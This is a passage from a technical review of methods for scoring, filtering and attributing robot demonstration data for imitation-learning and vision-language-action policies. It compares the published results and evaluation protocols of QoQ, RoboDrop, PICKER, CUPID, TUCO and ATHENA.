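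QoQ then averages over the whole demonstration. When Lee and colleagues selected single moments instead, their selection contained too many grasps and too few reaching motions.

The researchers tested QoQ on RoboMimic's Can task with 100 successful demonstrations, 100 failed ones and a trusted set of ten successes. Of the time steps that QoQ kept, 99.4 per cent came from successful demonstrations, compared with 67.8 per cent for Behavior Retrieval. The policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent for the best competing policy. However, the researchers also used what they already knew about the data. They told every method how many demonstrations to keep, and for QoQ alone they removed the reaching phase from the trusted demonstrations because they knew that successes and failures shared it.

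QoQ was tested on a Franka arm by fine-tuning GR00T N1, a VLA from NVIDIA, with the gradient of the model's flow-matching loss used in place of the log-likelihood. For the first task, grasping a banana, there were 60 successful and 40 failed demonstrations. Successful demonstrations made up 83.6 per cent of the time steps in QoQ's selection, compared with 58.7 per cent in the full set. The resulting policy succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for Behavior Retrieval. In another experiment, the trusted set showed the robot moving a banana, but the 80 training demonstrations showed it moving a peach, a mango, a snack and a pack of gum. Training on the half that QoQ rated highest gave 93.3 per cent success with the banana.

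The hardest detection test used 200 pen- and pencil-moving demonstrations from DROID, a collection recorded in many different environments. Of these, 133 were successes and 67 were failures, and the trusted set contained another 20 successes. QoQ's selection contained a larger share of successes than Behavior Retrieval's or FlowRetrieval's.

### Matching each moment to its context

*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) compares a demonstrated moment only with trusted moments from similar situations. It first narrows the trusted set to demonstrations with a similar written instruction, then uses a pretrained vision network to find the ten trusted moments whose camera images look most like the demonstrated one. It averages their gradients, giving the closest matches the most weight. The score is the cosine between this average and the demonstrated moment's gradient. The careless grip would now score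 about −0.9, because RoboDrop would compare it only with trusted grips.

RoboDrop scores demonstrations during a warm-up run, in which the policy trains once on every demonstrated moment in random order. It scores each moment as it comes up and recalculates the trusted gradients every 200 steps. A demonstration's moments are scattered through the run, so its average score reflects many stages of training. Developers then discard the warm-up policy and train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the demonstrations they keep.

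Xu and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On the Can task, RoboDrop's AUROC was 87.7 per cent. It fell to 79.6 per cent when they compared every moment with the average gradient of the whole trusted set, and to 83.5 per cent when they scored everything at one fixed checkpoint.

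In the main corruption tests, they damaged a tenth of the demonstrations in LIBERO and then removed the tenth with the lowest scores. One kind of damage added random noise to the actions. The other shifted the actions by two seconds relative to the images. The policies were copies of π0.5, a flow-matching VLA. Averaged over LIBERO's four task suites, removing RoboDrop's choices raised success from 84.0 to 91.6 per cent with shifted actions and from 91.3 to 95.1 per cent with noisy ones. Removing a random tenth gave 83.4 and 92.0 per cent. On the suite with the longest tasks, they also ran the competing methods:

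| Removed tenth | AUROC, shifted | AUROC, noisy | Success, shifted | Success, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Random | – | – | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| Behavior Retrieval | 81.8% | 91.0% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| DataMIL | 68.6% | 100% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
| QoQ | 61.6% | 100% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
| RoboDrop | 96.1% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| Exactly the damaged ones | – | – | 93.5% | 94.5% |

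QoQ and DataMIL detected noisy actions perfectly but often missed shifted ones. A shifted action is normal for the task but occurs at the wrong moment, so it may still agree with some trusted moment. Comparing it with trusted moments that have similar images makes the mismatch easier to detect.

Results on natural differences in quality are harder to interpret. On RoboMimic, RoboDrop distinguished proficient operators' demonstrations from the rest with an AUROC of 88.33 per cent, ahead of QoQ at 83.67 and DataMIL at 76.46. But ranking the demonstrations by length gave 84.08 per cent, because less skilled operators tend to take longer. An operator's proficiency is also an imperfect measure of a demonstration's usefulness, as Agia and colleagues found when they deleted demonstrations by quality label.

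For each of four real-robot tasks, proficient operators recorded 80 demonstrations and non-experts recorded 20. Success over 80 rollouts rose from 35.0 per cent without filtering to 67.5 per cent with RoboDrop's automatic rule for how many demonstrations to remove. When every method removed a fifth of the data, RoboDrop's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 rollouts, Behavior Retrieval's in 47, DataMIL's in 39 and QoQ's in 37. RoboDrop's lead over Behavior Retrieval could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues did not compare RoboDrop with CUPID, and their real-robot tests did not include a control that removed demonstrations at random.

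RoboDrop's optional automatic rule fits the demonstrations' scores with one bell curve and with two. If one curve describes them better, after a penalty for the extra parameters that two curves need, RoboDrop keeps every demonstration. Otherwise it removes those that belong to the lower-scoring curve with a probability above 0.8. In trials where 10 to 40 per cent of the demonstrations came from non-experts, 84 to 95 per cent of those it removed were non-expert. The researchers did not test the rule on a set with no non-expert demonstrations, where it should remove nothing. It could wrongly remove some there, because two curves can fit lopsided scores better than one even when every demonstration is good.

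### Comparing errors instead of gradients

Jeong and colleagues estimate a demonstration's effect without calculating gradients or training on it. Their method, PICKER, runs the pretrained policy on each demonstration and compares the policy's prediction errors with its errors on the trusted demonstrations.

To see why errors might be enough, take a policy whose last step is linear. It summarises what the robot observes in a vector *φ* and predicts the action *Wφ*. The error *e* is the demonstrated action minus the predicted one. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient with respect to *W* is −*eφ*ᵀ. The dot product of the gradients for a trusted moment *j* and a candidate moment is then

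$$\langle \nabla_W \ell_j, \nabla_W \ell\rangle = \langle \phi_j,\phi\rangle\,\langle e_j,e\rangle .$$

The first factor, the affinity, measures how similarly the policy represents the two situations. The second depends on whether the policy makes errors in the same direction in both. Suppose the policy would grip the part 4 millimetres lower than the trusted operator did. Training on another operator's recording of a similar situation would raise the grip if that operator also gripped higher than the policy predicts. If that operator gripped lower than the policy predicts, training would make the error worse, however similar the images look.

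Diffusion and flow-matching policies are not linear, and their errors also depend on the added noise. PICKER therefore uses the same four draws of noise for every moment and subtracts the average error for each draw. It then multiplies the affinity between two moments by the cosine between their errors, which ignores the errors' sizes. A candidate moment's score is the average of this product over its 64 best-matching trusted moments, and a demonstration's score is the average over its moments.

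PICKER often avoids demonstrations that look similar to the target task but show a different one. One target task was to place a book in the back compartment of a caddy. STRAP, which compares images, selected 23 demonstrations from the same scene in which the book goes in the front compartment. PICKER selected only four of those, along with 22 from another scene in which the book goes in the back.

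Jeong and colleagues tested it on three simulated benchmarks, where the goal was to find useful demonstrations of other tasks. LIBERO-100 had 4,500 candidates for ten target tasks, LIBERO-X had 2,114 for 15 target instructions, and RoboCasa365 had 29,732 for 17. They kept 450 candidates on the first two and about a tenth on the last. The table gives average success on the target tasks for two pretrained policies, Octo and SmolVLA.

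| Added to the target demonstrations | LIBERO-100, Octo | LIBERO-100, SmolVLA | LIBERO-X, Octo | LIBERO-X, SmolVLA | RoboCasa365, Octo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 25.2% | 16.9% | 15.1% | 17.6% |
| Random selection | 30.9% | 27.9% | 12.6% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| STRAP | 27.9% | 29.5% | 9.7% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| QoQ | 29.8% | 27.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| DataMIL | 30.8% | 29.1% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
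| RoboDrop | 33.4% | 31.3% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| PICKER | 35.3% | 32.9% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 19.5% |

QoQ did worse than random selection in three of the five columns. That doesn't contradict its results on failed demonstrations, because choosing helpful recordings of other tasks is a different problem from finding bad recordings of the same task. PICKER was also the fastest of the four methods that estimate an effect on the policy. On LIBERO-100 with Octo, PICKER took 2.1 minutes to score each target task, compared with 13.1 for QoQ, 20.5 for RoboDrop and 505.3 for DataMIL.

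Small differences in the table may not mean much. When Jeong and colleagues replaced PICKER's errors with exact ones computed by backward passes, the new selection shared 409 of its 450 demonstrations with the old one, yet average success fell from 35.3 to 31.3 per cent. Either the other 41 demonstrations mattered a lot, or success varies by several points for reasons unrelated to the scores.

PICKER is the least suited of these methods to investigating a failure, because it scores demonstrations using the policy as it was before fine-tuning. If two policies were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on the same demonstrations and only one of them dropped parts, PICKER would give each demonstration the same score for both policies.

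### Failures that the trusted set lacks

All three methods assume that if a demonstration improves the policy's predictions on trusted recordings, it also makes the robot more likely to succeed. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes on-expert error, which is the policy's error in situations that the expert's own runs pass through, from trajectory error, which builds up when the policy acts on its own. Scores based on trusted recordings estimate a demonstration's effect on on-expert error.

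If the part never tilts in the trusted set, for instance, the set contains no example of how to handle a tilted part. A demonstration in which the operator rescues a tilting part might then get a low score because its actions resemble nothing in the set, while a demonstration that teaches the wrong response to a tilt would not be scored lower for that mistake.

Cowling compared SmolVLA policies trained on different amounts of data. Among rollouts in which the arm moved, policies with lower error on held-out demonstrations tended to succeed more often (rank correlation −0.81), although more training data improves both error and success. Error had a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started moving.

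A trusted set can even give high scores to the data that caused a failure. In Cowling's study, idle time at the start of the recordings made a diffusion policy less likely to start moving. The held-out demonstrations also began with idle time, when the correct action is to stay still, as the failing policy did. If developers used such recordings as the trusted set, the harmful idle moments would match it and probably score well. The trusted set also would not reveal the effect of the dimmer test room, because it was recorded under the same lighting as the training data.

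For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the loss on held-out data can also rise while the policy's actions improve. In Cowling's diffusion policies and SmolVLA, held-out loss rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error in the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29 per cent. Cowling attributes this to long training, which makes the network pull noisy inputs towards memorised actions. Many of its intermediate predictions on new recordings then get worse, even as the final action improves. A gradient that reduces held-out loss may therefore not improve the robot's actions, particularly late in training. RoboDrop's short warm-up may avoid some of this problem.

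### Using recorded rollouts as the reference

Developers can cover the missing situations by comparing demonstrations with the robot's own runs. This requires having run the robot at some point, but they can reuse existing runs, and an investigator always has at least the run that failed.

*TUCO* includes a real-robot test with ten recorded successful rollouts for each of three tasks. Each method chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations, and the researchers trained a policy on these and the ten rollouts. Policies trained on random selections succeeded in 31 of 120 trials. A simplified version of DataMIL, which ranked demonstrations by how well their gradients agreed with the average gradient of the rollouts, had 75 successes. CUPID had 88, and TUCO's own method had 103. FAKTUAL, which here ignored the rollouts and chose demonstrations for their variety, had 74, so ranking by gradient agreement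 was clearly better than random selection but almost no better than choosing a varied set.

Successful rollouts still leave out the situations in which the robot fails, so Lee and colleagues also tried using failed rollouts, lowering a demonstration's score when it agreed with them. The task was to open a cabinet, and the training set had 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations. A policy trained on all 150 succeeded in 5 of 20 rollouts. The researchers calculated each demonstration's QoQ score against the 5 successes and again against the 15 failures, weighted each score by its number of rollouts, and subtracted the failure score from the success score. Training on the 100 demonstrations with the highest final scores produced a better policy than training on all 150.

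This could catch the idle recordings, because idle moments would match runs in which the arm never moved. It also has CUPID's problem with runs that are mostly correct. With 5 successes and 15 failures, a good reaching motion that has a cosine of 0.8 with both groups scores ¼ × 0.8 − ¾ × 0.8 = −0.4. If every demonstration contains the same reaching motion, the ranking doesn't change, because all of them lose the same amount. If only some contain it, those demonstrations rank lower for showing something the robot did correctly.

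An investigator could reduce this problem by scoring only the moments of the failed run around the drop, much as Lee and colleagues cut the reaching phase from their trusted demonstrations. The investigator would first have to decide which moments led to the failure. A stage-level diagnosis can suggest them, but if it is wrong, the scores will point to the wrong demonstrations.

### Finding a defect and explaining a failure

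In a detection test, the researchers know which demonstrations are bad because they damaged them or know who made them. Explaining a failure means finding out whether the policy would fail less often without certain demonstrations, and a damaged demonstration may have had little to do with the failure. When some of the LIBERO demonstrations had noisy actions, π0.5 failed in 8.75 per cent of rollouts. After Xu and colleagues removed every damaged demonstration and nothing else, it still failed in 3.9 per cent. So a perfect detector would have found the source of only about half the failures. With shifted actions, it would have found the source of about 70 per cent.

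In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) planted a defect much like the dropped part. A simulated arm had to carry a bowl to a plate, and in 64 of 80 demonstrations the gripper opened during the lift. Bedi scored the demonstrations with seven simple measures, none of them based on gradients, and trained a policy on the 60 that each measure rated best. The measure with the highest AUROC, 80.4 per cent, was based on when the gripper opened, but the policy trained on its selection succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time. Another measure, which compared each demonstration's overall path with the average good one, had an AUROC of 63.8 per cent, and its selection produced a policy that succeeded 90.0 per cent of the time. At least 44 of the 60 demonstrations in every selection were defective, so success must have depended on which defective ones remained. The study is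 small and covers one task, but it shows that the measure that best detects defects need not select the best training data.

Bedi also found that several measures detected the defect perfectly only because the defective demonstrations ran longer. When Bedi cut all the recordings to the same length, one measure's score fell to 44 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Length may also explain part of RoboDrop's result on RoboMimic, but not its results on damaged LIBERO demonstrations, where ranking by length gave an AUROC of only 53.3 per cent.

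In the TuckBox experiment, by contrast, the sliding demonstrations behind the failures had no defects. Scoring them against trusted demonstrations recorded before the researchers changed the weight inside the bin would have favored sliding. Only rollouts or trusted demonstrations with the new weight could have shown that sliding no longer worked.

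## Does removing low-scoring demonstrations make the policy better?

Removing low-scoring demonstrations can improve a policy, but the benefit depends on what the training set contains. In the most carefully controlled independent test, every demonstration was a successful human recording, and training on a selected subset never clearly beat training on all the data. CUPID's selections did about as well as keeping the shortest recordings. The gains are much larger when the data include failures or simulated runs that transfer badly to the real robot.

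### What a fair test needs

Suppose deleting the 50 lowest-scoring of the 150 demonstrations raises the arm's success rate from 70 to 76 per cent. The choice of demonstrations may not be the cause, because training on fewer demonstrations can itself change a policy, as random deletion did in TuckBox. A fair test therefore compares this policy with one trained after deleting 50 demonstrations at random, called a random-removal control, and with one trained on all the data. If random deletion gives 65 per cent and deletion by score gives 70, the scores contain useful information, but deleting by score is no better than keeping all the data, which also gives 70.

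Each of these policies needs several training runs because success rates can vary widely with the random seed. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), Bedi filtered demonstrations of a simulated task by one measure, then trained a policy on the rest with five random seeds. The success rates were 90, 3, 0, 97 and 100 per cent. The average was 58 per cent, but it would have been 31 per cent with only the first three seeds.

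Held-out loss can't replace these repeated runs. Cowling trained four SmolVLA policies with different seeds, and they varied widely in how often they started moving, but their error on held-out demonstrations differed by only about 1 per cent. Repeated rollouts matter too. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the same checkpoint can score differently when tested twice on a real arm.

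Researchers should also decide in advance which checkpoint to test, how many rollouts to run and which starting scenes to use. Otherwise they may unintentionally make choices that favour their method.

### An independent test of CUPID

*CuraEval*, published in October 2026, compares selected subsets of RoboMimic's mixed-skill demonstrations with random subsets and the full data. Each selected subset keeps 75, 150 or 225 of a task's 300 demonstrations. On a given task, all policies of the same type train for the same number of steps. The main experiments took 267 training runs and 44,100 rollouts.

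The researchers wrote their own implementation of CUPID and tested it on Square. They trained three scoring policies, ran each 100 times, and averaged the three rankings. This took about 36 GPU-hours, not counting the policies they then trained on the selected data. They compared CUPID with several simple rules that need no policy. One keeps the shortest demonstrations. Another keeps those with the least jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. A third keeps those with the lowest velocity power, which is the sum of squared speeds over a recording, so it favours short and slow demonstrations.

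| Training data on Square | Keep 75 | Keep 150 | Keep 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Shortest demonstrations | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Least jerk | – | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Least velocity power | – | 72.8% | 82.4% |

Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7 per cent. With 25 comparisons against random subsets, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no selection worked, so the researchers applied a correction for multiple comparisons. After the correction, none of CUPID's gains remained significant, but three others in the table did: those from the shortest 150 demonstrations, the 150 with the least jerk, and the 225 with the least velocity power.

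These results don't show that CUPID was worse than the simple rules. Its gain over random selection with 150 demonstrations was 6.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.8 points for the shortest demonstrations. But the researchers trained only three policies on each CUPID selection, compared with six on each of the three selections with significant gains. CUPID probably chose better than chance on Square, but the experiment doesn't show any advantage over choosing demonstrations by length, which takes no rollouts and almost no computation.

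No selection of demonstrations significantly beat training on all the data on either Square or Can, the other task in the main comparison. The best CUPID result on Square was 2.3 points above training on all the data, with a 95 per cent interval of −1.5 to +6.1 points, so a useful gain is still possible. When CUPID kept only 75 demonstrations, success was 17 points lower than with all the data.

Choosing demonstrations by a poor measure can also make the policy much worse. One selection kept the 75 demonstrations that added most to the variety of the arm's paths. Its policy succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 59.8 to 62.5 per cent for three random subsets. Of those 75 demonstrations, 51 came from the less skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. But operator skill doesn't fully explain the results. Two other selections based on variety kept the same number of demonstrations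 from each skill level, and their policies succeeded 47.0 and 58.0 per cent of the time.

### What a simple score measures

Some scores that seem to measure quality turn out to measure length. One published score adds up the power at every frequency of the arm's recorded positions, on the theory that clumsy motion has more power. For a recording with *T* positions *x*(*t*), *CuraEval* shows that this total is

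$$W = T\sum_t \lVert x(t)\rVert^2 = T^2\,\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

The last factor is the average squared distance of the gripper from the origin of the coordinate system. Shuffling the positions would leave *W* unchanged, so *W* can't distinguish smooth motion from jerky motion. The average squared distance varies little between recordings of the same task, so *T*² determines nearly all of the ranking. On Square, the correlation with length was 0.999, and the two rules kept the same 150 demonstrations.

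Recording length is still a reasonable guide to an operator's skill. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) found that length alone distinguished the best from the worst operators on Can with an AUROC of 95.7 per cent. A published smoothness score reached 95.2 per cent on the same recordings. Among recordings of nearly equal length, the smoothness score's AUROC fell to 62.8 per cent, with an interval that included chance level (50 per cent).

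A selection's success is also weak evidence of which deleted demonstrations were harmful. On Square, the rankings by jerk and by length had a correlation of −0.24, so the two rules tended to favour different demonstrations. CUPID's ranking had a correlation of −0.14 with the ranking by length. Yet with 150 demonstrations, all three rules produced policies that succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. If an investigator deleted 150 demonstrations and the robot improved, deleting a quite different set might have improved it just as much.

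### Do scoring policies agree about individual demonstrations?

*CuraEval* used three scoring policies to rank demonstrations by value with CUPID, and the rankings were only weakly correlated (between 0.16 and 0.31 for each pair). Any two rankings shared about 27 to 29 of their top 75 demonstrations, while two random selections of 75 would share about 19.

This is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to identify a particular demonstration. Suppose two rankings have a correlation of 0.25 and their scores follow a bell curve. The demonstration ranked worst of 300 in one would typically be around 70th from the bottom in the other, and would be among the bottom 30 only about three times in ten. So if demonstration 37 ranks last with one policy, a different demonstration would probably rank last after retraining with a new seed and scoring again.

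The disagreement has two possible sources, and the experiment can't separate them. Each scoring policy had its own 100 rollouts, so the rankings differed partly because different runs happened to succeed or fail. CUPID's gradient estimate is noisy enough for this to matter. The policies also differed, and two policies trained on the same data may fail for different reasons, so each ranking could be correct for its own policy. Scoring the demonstrations twice with the same policy, using fresh rollouts each time, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the rollouts. An investigator could do this with the policy that failed before trusting any individual score.

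Averaging over more policies would make the ranking more stable. If a typical pair of rankings has a correlation of 0.24, the standard formula for the reliability of an average implies that two separate averages, each of three rankings, would have a correlation of about 0.49. Reaching 0.9 would take roughly 30 scoring policies and 3,000 rollouts, or 25 hours of arm time at 30 seconds per rollout. The averaged ranking would describe how a demonstration affects policies trained on this data in general, so it could still be wrong about the one policy that dropped the part.

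### A gain that disappeared under a new protocol

The researchers behind *CuraEval* first measured each policy by its best checkpoint, using 50 rollouts per checkpoint. They later switched to the final checkpoint, with 200 rollouts and the same evaluation seed for every policy. For the same three training seeds on Square, keeping the shortest 225 demonstrations had these effects:

| Policy and protocol | All data | Shortest 225 | Difference |
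|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, original protocol | 76.7% | 86.7% | +10.0 points |
| Diffusion policy, new protocol | 80.5% | 79.5% | −1.0 point |
| Recurrent policy, original protocol | 76.0% | 82.7% | +6.7 points |
| Recurrent policy, new protocol | 67.2% | 66.2% | −1.0 point |

The new results show that the original ten-point gain was unreliable, but they don't show that the selection makes the policies worse. For the diffusion policy, the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 3.2, and for the recurrent policy it is much wider.

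Choosing the best checkpoint tends to exaggerate success. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and a researcher tests each one with 50 independent rollouts. The best of the 20 results would average about 90 per cent. This can't be the whole explanation for the reversal, though. When trained on all the data, the diffusion policies scored lower under the original protocol than under the new one, even though choosing the best checkpoint should have raised their original scores. The number of rollouts and the evaluation seed changed at the same time, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each.

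Published curation studies use different evaluation protocols. *CuraEval* notes that FAKTUAL, which selects for variety, was evaluated by its best result over 20 checkpoints. This can favor a checkpoint that scored well by chance. Agia and colleagues avoided this problem in CUPID's simulated results by averaging the last ten checkpoints.

### How far the negative result extends

The independent test of CUPID covers only Square, where Agia and colleagues had already found it hard to improve the policy by deleting data. They saw their clearest simulated gains on Transport. *CuraEval* includes a small experiment on Transport but doesn't test CUPID there, and its Transport policies were still improving when training stopped.

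The policies in the test also received exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images, so they couldn't fail the way the Bookshelf policy did, by responding to the colour of the background. Both CUPID and the simple rules might perform differently on image-based policies, VLAs or real robots. The researchers also wrote their own version of CUPID, so some of its weakness could come from their implementation.

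Policies trained on the 75 shortest demonstrations matched the success of those trained on 75 random ones, with about 40 per cent less data. The short demonstrations averaged 159 time steps, compared with 269 for the whole dataset. The researchers revised the evaluation and added training runs after seeing initial results, and they describe the study as exploratory.

### Tests with planted defects

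When every demonstration succeeds, nobody knows for certain which ones harm the policy. Several studies have therefore deliberately added defects to the data or used recordings with known failures. None of them tests influence functions, but they show how much a perfect selection could improve the policy and how easily a plausible score can fail to identify that selection.

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), Bedi damaged 40 per cent of the demonstrations of a simple simulated task in which a gripper carries an object to a goal. Bedi then trained each policy on 150 demonstrations drawn at random from those a measure had kept. The uncurated baseline used a random 150 from the full set, which makes it a fair control.

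In one experiment, some demonstrations had mild damage such as shaky motion. A policy trained on the uncurated data succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for one trained only on clean demonstrations. Removing demonstrations with unusual action statistics raised success to 71.3 per cent, although results varied widely between the three seeds.

In the other experiment, the flawed demonstrations showed the gripper opening early and dropping the object. The uncurated policy succeeded 36.0 per cent of the time, and the policy trained on clean demonstrations 62.7 per cent. Filtering with the same measure of unusual actions gave a success rate of 35.3 per cent. The best measure, which also took into account where the arm and object went, gave 48.0 per cent. Bedi argues that shaky motions roughly cancel out when a policy learns from many of them, while early releases all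 train it towards the same wrong action.

In later studies of more realistic tasks, Bedi planted an early release in four fifths of the demonstrations. In the bowl experiment, the policy trained on one selection succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for the uncurated policy. But Bedi trained no policy on a random selection of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing well. Variation between seeds is another concern. On one task in the follow-up study, uncurated policies averaged 64.0 per cent over five seeds, slightly better than the 58.0 per cent for policies trained on demonstrations selected with the single measure that Bedi had carried over from the earlier work.

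In the follow-up, Bedi also divided each recording into four stages (approach, descent, lift and transport), scored each stage with the measure that seemed best for it, and averaged the four rankings. This was never the best of the three strategies compared. The defect was only in the lift, so averaging gave three quarters of the weight to stages that contained no defect. An investigator who already knows that the robot fails during the lift may do better to ignore the scores for the other stages.

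Bassi used real failures from a scripted controller instead of planted ones. Of 3,900 attempts at Can, 716 succeeded, and every attempt lasted exactly 150 steps, so length did not distinguish failures from successes. Removing the right demonstrations helped a great deal here. A policy trained only on the successes succeeded 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for a policy trained on a random half of the attempts.

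But none of the four motion scores that Bassi tried on this policy beat random selection, and one lowered the success rate to 24.0 per cent. That one measures how far a motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself. In the failed attempt that Bassi examined in detail, the gripper mostly hovered in place, so its motion stayed close to the smoothed copy. The successful attempt included a large movement down to the can and got a worse score.

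The effect of selecting demonstrations also depended on the policy. Keeping the attempts with the least jerk made no detectable difference to the policy described above, but training a diffusion policy on the same selection raised its success rate to 21.2 per cent, from 11.6 per cent with random selection. Bassi suggests that the way the policies represented actions may explain part of this difference. A low score does not mean that a demonstration will harm every policy trained on it. Bassi's results also changed with more seeds. With five seeds per condition, selecting by any of the four scores appeared to make the policy worse than random selection did. With ten, the apparent harm from two of the scores could have been due to chance.

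### Choosing demonstrations as a set

CUPID ranks each demonstration separately, so it may keep many that have the same effect. *TUCO* adds a measure of coverage to choose a more varied set. This measure uses the differences in a demonstration's influence across individual rollouts, which CUPID's total doesn't show.

Suppose a robot has succeeded once with the part on the left, once in the middle and once on the right. Demonstrations A and B both have influences of (3, 0, 0) on these three successes, and C has (0, 3, 0). All three total 3, so CUPID ranks them equally. Because all the returns are +1, TUCO subtracts each demonstration's average, leaving (2, −1, −1) for A and B and (−1, 2, −1) for C. Once A is in the set, B adds little because its vector points in the same direction, so TUCO ranks C above B.

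With only two rollouts, the method can count two demonstrations as redundant even though each supports a different rollout. For example, if their influences are (2, 0) and (0, 2), subtracting the averages leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The coverage formula treats these exactly opposite directions as the same.

*TUCO* reports that its method had or tied for the highest success rate in 18 of 25 combinations of task and dataset size in RoboMimic. With half of a 192-demonstration training set for Square removed, its policy succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time, 14.2 points more than with CUPID and also more than a policy trained on the full set. This conflicts with Agia and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of Square's demonstrations are useful. The result is also more favourable to curation than those in *CuraEval*, although the training sets and evaluation protocols differed. In separate simulated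 tests with training data from two simulators, adding coverage to CUPID's scores raised success by only 2.1 points on average.

The strongest evidence for influence scores comes from the real-robot test in *TUCO*, where each policy also learned from ten real recordings. The results for each task include a second control, trained on all the simulated demonstrations:

| Simulated data | Peg | StackCube | CupCake |
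|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Random 600 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| CUPID's 600 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| TUCO's 600 | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials of one checkpoint, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Still, CUPID's advantage over both controls on Peg and CupCake is far larger than any difference between selections in *CuraEval*. This is probably because many of the simulated demonstrations were unhelpful on the real robot, so there was much more to gain from choosing well. On StackCube, where a random half already did fairly well, CUPID had only three more successes in 40 trials.

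Those gains also depended on the test conditions. When the researchers put a coloured light strip around the hole in the Peg task, success fell from 75 to 15 per cent for the policy trained on CUPID's selection and from 82.5 to 25 per cent for the one trained on TUCO's. A policy trained on the ten real recordings alone succeeded 15 per cent of the time with or without the strip.

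## Can attribution be run on billion-parameter robot models?

Attribution can be run on models of this size, at least for the demonstrations that developers use in fine-tuning. *ATHENA*, published in June 2026, scored demonstrations for 50 tasks on the 3.3-billion-parameter π0. Its shortcuts reduced the calculation from an estimated 8,055 GPU-hours, or 11 months on one graphics card, to 25.7 GPU-hours. But nobody has checked the scores against the results of retraining, and nobody appears to have traced a robot's behaviour to individual items of pretraining data.

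### Where the cost comes from

Training and attribution both need gradients, but training needs only their sum over a batch of examples, which a graphics card can calculate without storing each example's gradient. Attribution needs a separate gradient for every time step, with one entry for every parameter. For π0, each gradient takes about 13 gigabytes. The 2,500 simulated demonstrations in *ATHENA* total 9.34 hours and contain about 560,500 time steps, so storing every gradient in full would take more than seven petabytes.

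Random projection shortens each gradient to 4,096 numbers, but the projection is itself expensive. Write *D* for the number of parameters, *P* for the shortened length and *N* for the number of time steps. Multiplying one gradient by a *D* × *P* matrix takes *DP* multiplications. Building the Gauss-Newton matrix from the shortened gradients takes *NP*², and inverting it takes about *P*³. The total is roughly

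$$NDP + NP^2 + P^3.$$

For π0 these terms are about 7.6 × 10¹⁸, 9.4 × 10¹² and 6.9 × 10¹⁰, so nearly all the work is in the gradients. The measured times are similarly lopsided:

| | Without shortcuts | With ATHENA's shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the gradients | *NDP* | *N*√(*DP*) |
| Cost of the inverse | *NP*² + *P*³ | *NPr* |
| Extra memory for the gradients | about 13 GB for each time step | about 1 GB |
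| GPU-hours for the gradients | 8,004.6 | 23.2 |
| GPU-hours for the inverse | 50.0 | 2.5 |

Here *r* is the number of directions that the approximate inverse keeps. Much of the original running time came from memory limits rather than arithmetic. Full gradients took up so much memory that even a card with 140 gigabytes had to process one time step at a time, at about 51 seconds each. The 50 hours for the inverse also seem high, since a modern card can do ten trillion multiplications in about a second. Most of that time probably went on moving data or other overheads.

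### Projecting two short vectors instead of a long gradient

Most of a VLA's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector *x* by a matrix of weights. For each input, training software calculates an error vector *δ*, the slope of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the product *δx*ᵀ. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs has 4.2 million weights, but the two vectors have only 4,096 entries in total.

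ATHENA projects the two vectors first and multiplies them afterwards, which gives the same result as applying both projections to the full gradient:

$$P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,(\delta x^{\top})\,P_{\text{in}} = (P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\delta)\,(P_{\text{in}}^{\top}x)^{\top}.$$

If *P*_in and *P*_out each shorten a vector to 16 numbers, the layer's gradient becomes a 16 × 16 table of 256 numbers. Computing the table takes about 66,000 multiplications, whereas projecting the full gradient to 256 numbers would take more than a billion. The saving is smaller in a VLA, which processes hundreds of image and text tokens at each time step, because the gradient is a sum of such products, one for each token. The software still never has to build the full gradient. The technique comes from LoGRA, a method for language models.

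The saving reduces accuracy. If the projections are random Gaussian matrices, an ordinary projection to 256 numbers estimates the squared length of one such product with a typical error of about 9 per cent. Projecting each vector to 16 numbers raises the error to about 52 per cent, because each short projection is less accurate and the errors compound. Errors from different layers partly cancel when the software adds them up. But *ATHENA* compares only the running times of the two versions, not their scores.

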